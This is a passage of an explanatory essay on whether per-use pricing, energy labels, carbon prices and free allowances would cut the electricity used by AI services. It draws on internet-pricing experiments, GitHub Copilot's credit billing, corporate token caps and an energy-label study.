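Charging half a cent per answer halves this person's use. Each of the 20 answers they forgo was worth less than half a cent to them, so they lose less than 10 cents' worth of answers and save 4.8 Wh.

Half a cent is far more than the answer costs to supply, though. The hardware and electricity for a short answer cost roughly 0.025 cents, and a price that low would deter only requests worth less than that to the user. Higher prices save more electricity, but they also discourage people from requesting answers that are worth more than they cost to produce.

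Charging by use or showing the energy cost can reduce unrequested AI output only if people can refuse it. If Google charged half a cent for each AI Overview, users would want to turn the summaries off, but Google offers no setting for that. They would have to search less or use another search engine.

### Evidence from internet access

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested metered internet access in the Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX). About 70 faculty members, staff and students could choose between different qualities of connection at different prices. *Demand for different qualities of service for Internet access*, a review of the first four experiments, reports that people adjusted their use to the price, but that some responded much more strongly than others.

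Richard Edell and Pravin Varaiya, who worked on INDEX, drew on it in *Providing Internet Access* to argue that flat rates waste resources and force light users to subsidise heavy ones, and that both customers and suppliers would gain if prices reflected the cost of the service. In a 1999 lecture abstract quoted in *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, Varaiya called flat-rate pricing "unviable" and said that 20% of users accounted for 80% of the traffic.

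Home internet providers kept charging flat rates anyway. One reason may be that people dislike watching a meter, since the INDEX participants preferred a scheme with a flat-rate element. The trial is good evidence that a price changes behaviour, but it covered only 70 people at one university, so it can't show how much a price would change AI use.

Nevo (2016) studied a much more common arrangement, the three-part tariff, using detailed records from home broadband subscribers. They paid a fixed fee for a monthly data allowance and paid extra for anything beyond it. Downloading a film early in the month cost nothing at the time, but it made a charge at the end of the month more likely. Subscribers took this into account, so the allowance affected their use before it ran out. In simulations based on these choices, usage-based pricing "eliminates low-value traffic".

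GitHub's Copilot plans have had the same three parts since June 2026, which suggests that some programmers will limit their use while they still have credits left.

### What happened when coding tools added meters

Before June 2026, GitHub counted most Copilot use in "premium requests", so a quick question and a coding session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount. In April, GitHub announced a switch to token-based credits, saying it had absorbed much of the cost of the longer sessions and could not sustain this. The $10 monthly plan now includes $10 of credits. Users who run out can no longer fall back on a cheaper model.

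Reported use rose even though heavy users had a clear reason to cut back. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October that credit consumption from GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled.

This doesn't show that charging by use had no effect, because GitHub changed several other things at about the same time. From June to August, it gave business customers extra credits, raising the monthly amount per user from $19 to $30 on the Business plan and from $39 to $70 on the Enterprise plan. It had paused some business sign-ups in April, and on 28 August GitHub (2026) announced that it would reopen them. Agents were also becoming the usual way to use the product.

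The starting point for Nadella's comparison is also unclear. He was reporting on the three months to the end of September, and the credits had existed only since 1 June. If he compared that quarter with the previous one, he was comparing three months of credits with one month, so the total would have tripled even if monthly use had stayed the same.

The change may have encouraged some people to use more. GitHub had been restricting its heaviest users to control its costs, and said it would loosen those limits once it could charge for the extra use. A programmer who would have had to stop at the limit before could now pay to continue.

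#### When the employer pays

Charging by use gives people little reason to use less if someone else pays. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output. Spending on Claude Code tokens rose 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By the rough conversion used for Anthropic's figures, that is a rise from about 2.4 to 49 kWh a month.

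The company paid for every token, but its developers could make more requests for free, and doing so helped them meet a target. Some employers even rewarded use itself. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amazon ranked employees by the number of tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that by June 2026, Meta, Uber and AT&T had begun capping their employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. In an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Zhang (2026) reports that Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year by April, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. The software company Databricks set no limit for its engineers.

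Citi's response to usage-based billing probably reduced the energy per request more than the number of requests. According to 404 Media's reporting, summarised in *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets* (Nolan, 2026), the bank moved from flat subscription pricing to usage-based billing in June. On 24 June it disabled two versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which accounted for most of the increase in consumption, according to an internal email. It had already told staff which cheaper models to use for simple questions.

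These cases suggest that charging by use reduces use among people who see the bill, but that the response can take months and come as a company-wide rule. None of the companies has published how much electricity, or even how many tokens, its limits saved. A cap can also be high. By the same rough conversion, $1,500 buys tokens that take nearly 90 kWh to generate, about a tenth of an American household's monthly electricity use.

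Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for Microsoft 365 Copilot Business customers from 1 December 2026, with a limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Customers can set the limit to zero. If they don't, their employees can keep using eligible services beyond what the licence includes, so in this case metered billing could increase use.

### What the seller gains

Companies that offer AI for free save money by using less computing for each answer, while companies that charge by the token earn more by using more. Charging by use can therefore lead to more electricity use than offering AI for free.

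Take the imaginary person who requests 40 free answers a week, or 20 at half a cent each. Suppose the free service uses a small model and the metered one a large model. In the Microsoft researchers' simulation, typical queries to two such models used 0.06 Wh and 0.31 Wh:

- **Free service:** 40 × 0.06 Wh = 2.4 Wh a week
- **Metered service:** 20 × 0.31 Wh = 6.2 Wh a week

The metered service uses 2.6 times as much electricity as the free one while giving half as many answers. Because the price halves the number of answers, metering would save electricity here only if each metered answer used less than twice as much as a free one.

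Part of this difference could reflect what customers want, since people often pay to get a better model, and a better answer may save them a second request. But some metered tokens are wasted. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a study by Wu, Anderson and Guha in which coding models repeatedly wrote programs that would not compile, and revised solutions that already passed their tests. The customer pays for those tokens on a metered plan, while the seller pays for them on a free or flat-rate plan.

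The free provider's incentive is also limited, because it encourages Google to make each AI Overview cheap but not necessarily to show fewer of them. At 0.025 cents each, 1 to 2.5 trillion summaries would cost $250 million to $625 million a year. That is enough to justify a lot of engineering work on efficiency, but only 0.1 to 0.3% of Google's 2024 search revenue. If the summaries keep even a small share of users from switching to a competitor, Google gains by showing them widely.

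#### What competition changes

Kristensen and Klicius (2026), in *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, describe GitHub's efforts to reduce wasted work across a complete coding task. They also warn that shorter outputs can cost more. If a brief reply leaves out something the agent needs, for example, the agent may have to call the model again and resend a long conversation. GitHub bills by the token, so reducing waste lowers its revenue from each task, but may help it keep the customer.

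Automatic model selection has a similar effect. Nadella said 90% of Copilot queries used a mode that picks a model for each task based on quality, speed and cost. Zhang reports that companies are also moving simple tasks to cheaper or open models, which lets them control costs without using AI less. Cheaper models are often smaller, so energy per task should usually fall.

Competition also lowers prices, which encourages use. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reported in September 2026 that Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday were offering discounts on AI products to customers tired of pricing changes. Competition therefore tends to reduce the energy used per task but increase the number of tasks. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly customers respond to price.

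### How fast use must grow to cancel an efficiency gain

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the electricity needed for a task fell at the same rate, use would have to grow 13-fold in a year to cancel the saving. Growth compounds, so the monthly rate is the twelfth root of 13:

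**13^(1/12) ≈ 1.24, or 24% growth a month**

At that rate, use doubles about every three months. The table gives the break-even growth for this and other rates of improvement:

| Yearly fall in energy per task | Monthly growth in use that cancels it | Time for use to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6% | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 10% | 7.6 months |
| 13-fold | 24% | 3.2 months |
| 33-fold (Google's median prompt, 2024 to 2025) | 34% | 2.4 months |

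Energy per task may fall more slowly than the cost Epoch AI measured, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware, competition and thinner profit margins. Estimates of the price decline also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a harder one.

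Economists measure the response to price with elasticity. If the elasticity is *e*, ignoring the minus sign, a 13-fold fall in price multiplies use by 13 to the power *e*. Suppose that energy per task and the price both fall 13-fold:

- **Elasticity of 0.5:** use grows 3.6-fold and electricity falls by 72%.
- **Elasticity of 1:** use grows 13-fold and electricity stays the same.
- **Elasticity of 1.2:** use grows 22-fold and electricity rises by 67%.

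No good estimate exists of how much AI use changes with price. The totals show that growth has exceeded efficiency gains at some large companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include training and research as well as answers for users.

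Some of this growth came from new abilities rather than a rebound effect. Zhang reports that agents tripled companies' AI bills even though prices per token kept falling. People also tend to spend what they save on better models instead of buying the same performance for less.

Where a data centre can't get more power, the rebound may cancel the whole energy saving. *Position* points out that if an operator halves the energy per token, the same power supply can produce up to twice as many tokens. An operator with customers waiting would have a strong reason to produce them, and the site's electricity use would then stay the same. The extra output might still replace output from a less efficient data centre elsewhere.

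For free features that users didn't request, the company's decisions cause the rebound. Users already pay nothing, so cheaper inference doesn't lower their price, but it gives Google a reason to put summaries on more searches or make them more elaborate. Metering users would not restrain Google, but a limit on the feature's total electricity use would. Such a limit would be hard to enforce while Google publishes no figure for that use.

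### Showing people the energy cost

AI services can show energy use on a label without charging for it. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two fictional AI models in an online experiment. Everyone saw performance ratings of five stars for one model and three for the other. About half also saw an energy rating modelled on the European Union's A to G appliance label, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B.

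The two models were secretly the same one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. This let the researchers test whether people's expectations affected their experience.

| Information shown | Participants | Chose the three-star model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 192 | 4.7% |
| Performance and energy rating | 173 | 39.3% |

The effect was stronger among people with more pro-environmental attitudes. If the efficient model had really used 0.06 Wh per answer and the other 0.31 Wh, and everyone had asked for the same number of answers, the label would have cut the group's electricity use by about 29%.

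The researchers also checked for moral licensing, in which people who have done something virtuous feel free to be less careful afterwards. Among those who saw the label, people who chose the efficient model sent a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the rest, and their prompts were about the same length. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the researchers calculate that their test had very little chance of detecting an effect, so it is still unclear whether people who pick a "green" model go on to use it more.

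Those who chose the efficient model were less satisfied, with a median score of 5.33 compared with 6, and rated the quality of its answers slightly lower. Klesel and Messer describe this as a placebo effect, since both groups used the same model. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start. People who are enthusiastic about AI might prefer a five-star model and also give higher ratings to whatever they use. Researchers would have to assign the labels at random to separate the two explanations.

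The label would probably have a smaller effect in everyday use. Participants earned £1 for about ten minutes and had no stake in the answers, so they lost little by giving up two stars. Someone writing a job application may care more about quality. Klesel and Messer also expect a weaker effect outside the laboratory, and cite research in which comparing households' energy use with their neighbours' typically reduced it by only 2%.

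An energy label also works only when users have a choice. A label on a search summary appears after the summary has been generated, and software now selects the model for most Copilot queries. Showing the energy rating beside an off switch, or using it to set the default for automatic selection, would cover more of these answers than showing it beside a list of models.

#### The state of efficiency labels

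The AI industry has no widely used standard energy label. Hugging Face's AI Energy Score rates open-weight models, which outsiders can download and test. The most popular commercial chatbots run on closed models, so their owners would have to supply the energy data or let someone else measure the models.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommends standard energy measures for the whole life of an AI system. Klesel and Messer say the EU's AI Act requires companies to document energy use, but one of the two articles of the Act they cite concerns voluntary codes of conduct. Documentation for regulators also doesn't give users an energy rating.

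AI models are harder to label for energy efficiency than light bulbs, because two bulbs can produce the same amount of light but two models may give answers of different quality. A single letter grade for a model would also hide how its energy use varies with answer length, batching and reasoning. An efficient model that needed three attempts could use more electricity than a less efficient one that succeeded the first time.

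### What a carbon price would change

A carbon price charges for emissions, usually by making power stations pay, and electricity buyers then see it in their bills. Suppose the price is $100 a tonne and the grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. For a response that uses 0.24 Wh:

**0.00024 kWh × 400 grams = 0.096 grams**

**0.096 grams × $100 per tonne ≈ 0.001 cents**

A realistic carbon price would add about one cent to the cost of a thousand responses, too little to make anyone skip a question. The carbon price would have to be around $52,000 a tonne to add the half-cent per response that halved use in the imaginary example.

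Even heavy users would hardly notice a carbon charge. At the estimated 165 kWh a year, a programmer with a coding agent would owe an extra $6.60, compared with about $2,900 for the AI itself. The charge would be higher for very long tasks. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a benchmark in which the first runs averaged 27.2 million tokens each. If their energy per token matched the estimate for the TraceLab sessions on a small model, the charge would be about 0.2 cents per run. That is well over 200 times the charge for one short response, but still tiny compared with the price of the tokens.

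A carbon price would affect data centre operators much more. At $100 a tonne, it would add 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, raising an electricity price of 8 cents by half. On a grid that emits 50 grams, it would add only half a cent. This would give operators a reason to build on cleaner grids, move flexible work such as training to hours with plenty of wind or solar power, and replace inefficient chips sooner. Alphabet's electricity accounted for 15.1 million tonnes of location-based emissions in 2025, which would cost about $1.5 billion at that price.

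The total cost of supplying an answer would rise by about 4%, much less than the electricity price, because most of that cost is hardware. A carbon price would therefore affect where companies get their electricity more than how many answers they generate. It would not address water use, and could increase the estimated amount by favouring hydropower.

### Poorer users and free allowances

Charging by use cuts the requests people are least willing to pay for, which depends on their income as well as on how useful the answers are. A pupil who can't afford a tutor might skip an explanation that would have helped a great deal, while a well-paid programmer keeps generating drafts to throw away. Use that economists call low-value can therefore matter a lot to people with little money.

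The charges could be small. Ten answers a day at 0.025 cents each would cost about 91 cents a year. But sellers also want to recover the cost of developing models, and even a tiny charge requires an account and a way to pay. Most American AI users rely on free chatbots, so a charge for every answer would affect a very large number of people who use little electricity.

A free allowance can spare light users from paying while still charging for most use. Suppose 100 people request a total of 1,000 answers a week, and 20 of them account for 80% of the requests, the pattern Varaiya described for internet traffic. The 80 light users then request 2.5 answers each, and the 20 heavy users request 40 each. If everyone gets five free answers a week, the light users pay nothing, but each heavy user still pays for 35 answers. Those paid answers make up 70% of the total.

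Accenture adopted something similar for its staff. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that some employees had been spending as much as $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 figure illustrated one part of how it funds AI tools. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) reported that the leaked memo allowed higher spending if a project's budget covered it. Waterschoot considers this sensible because everyone gets basic access and someone has to justify any spending beyond that.

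The design of an allowance affects how much electricity it saves. GitHub lets companies pool their employees' credits, so heavy users can use what light users leave over. This is fairer to a company that has paid for all the credits, but fewer of them go unused. The unit also matters, because if a chatbot's allowance counts answers, someone can use all of it on long reasoning tasks, which take far more energy than ordinary questions. An allowance that counts tokens, and deducts more for larger models, would follow electricity use more closely.
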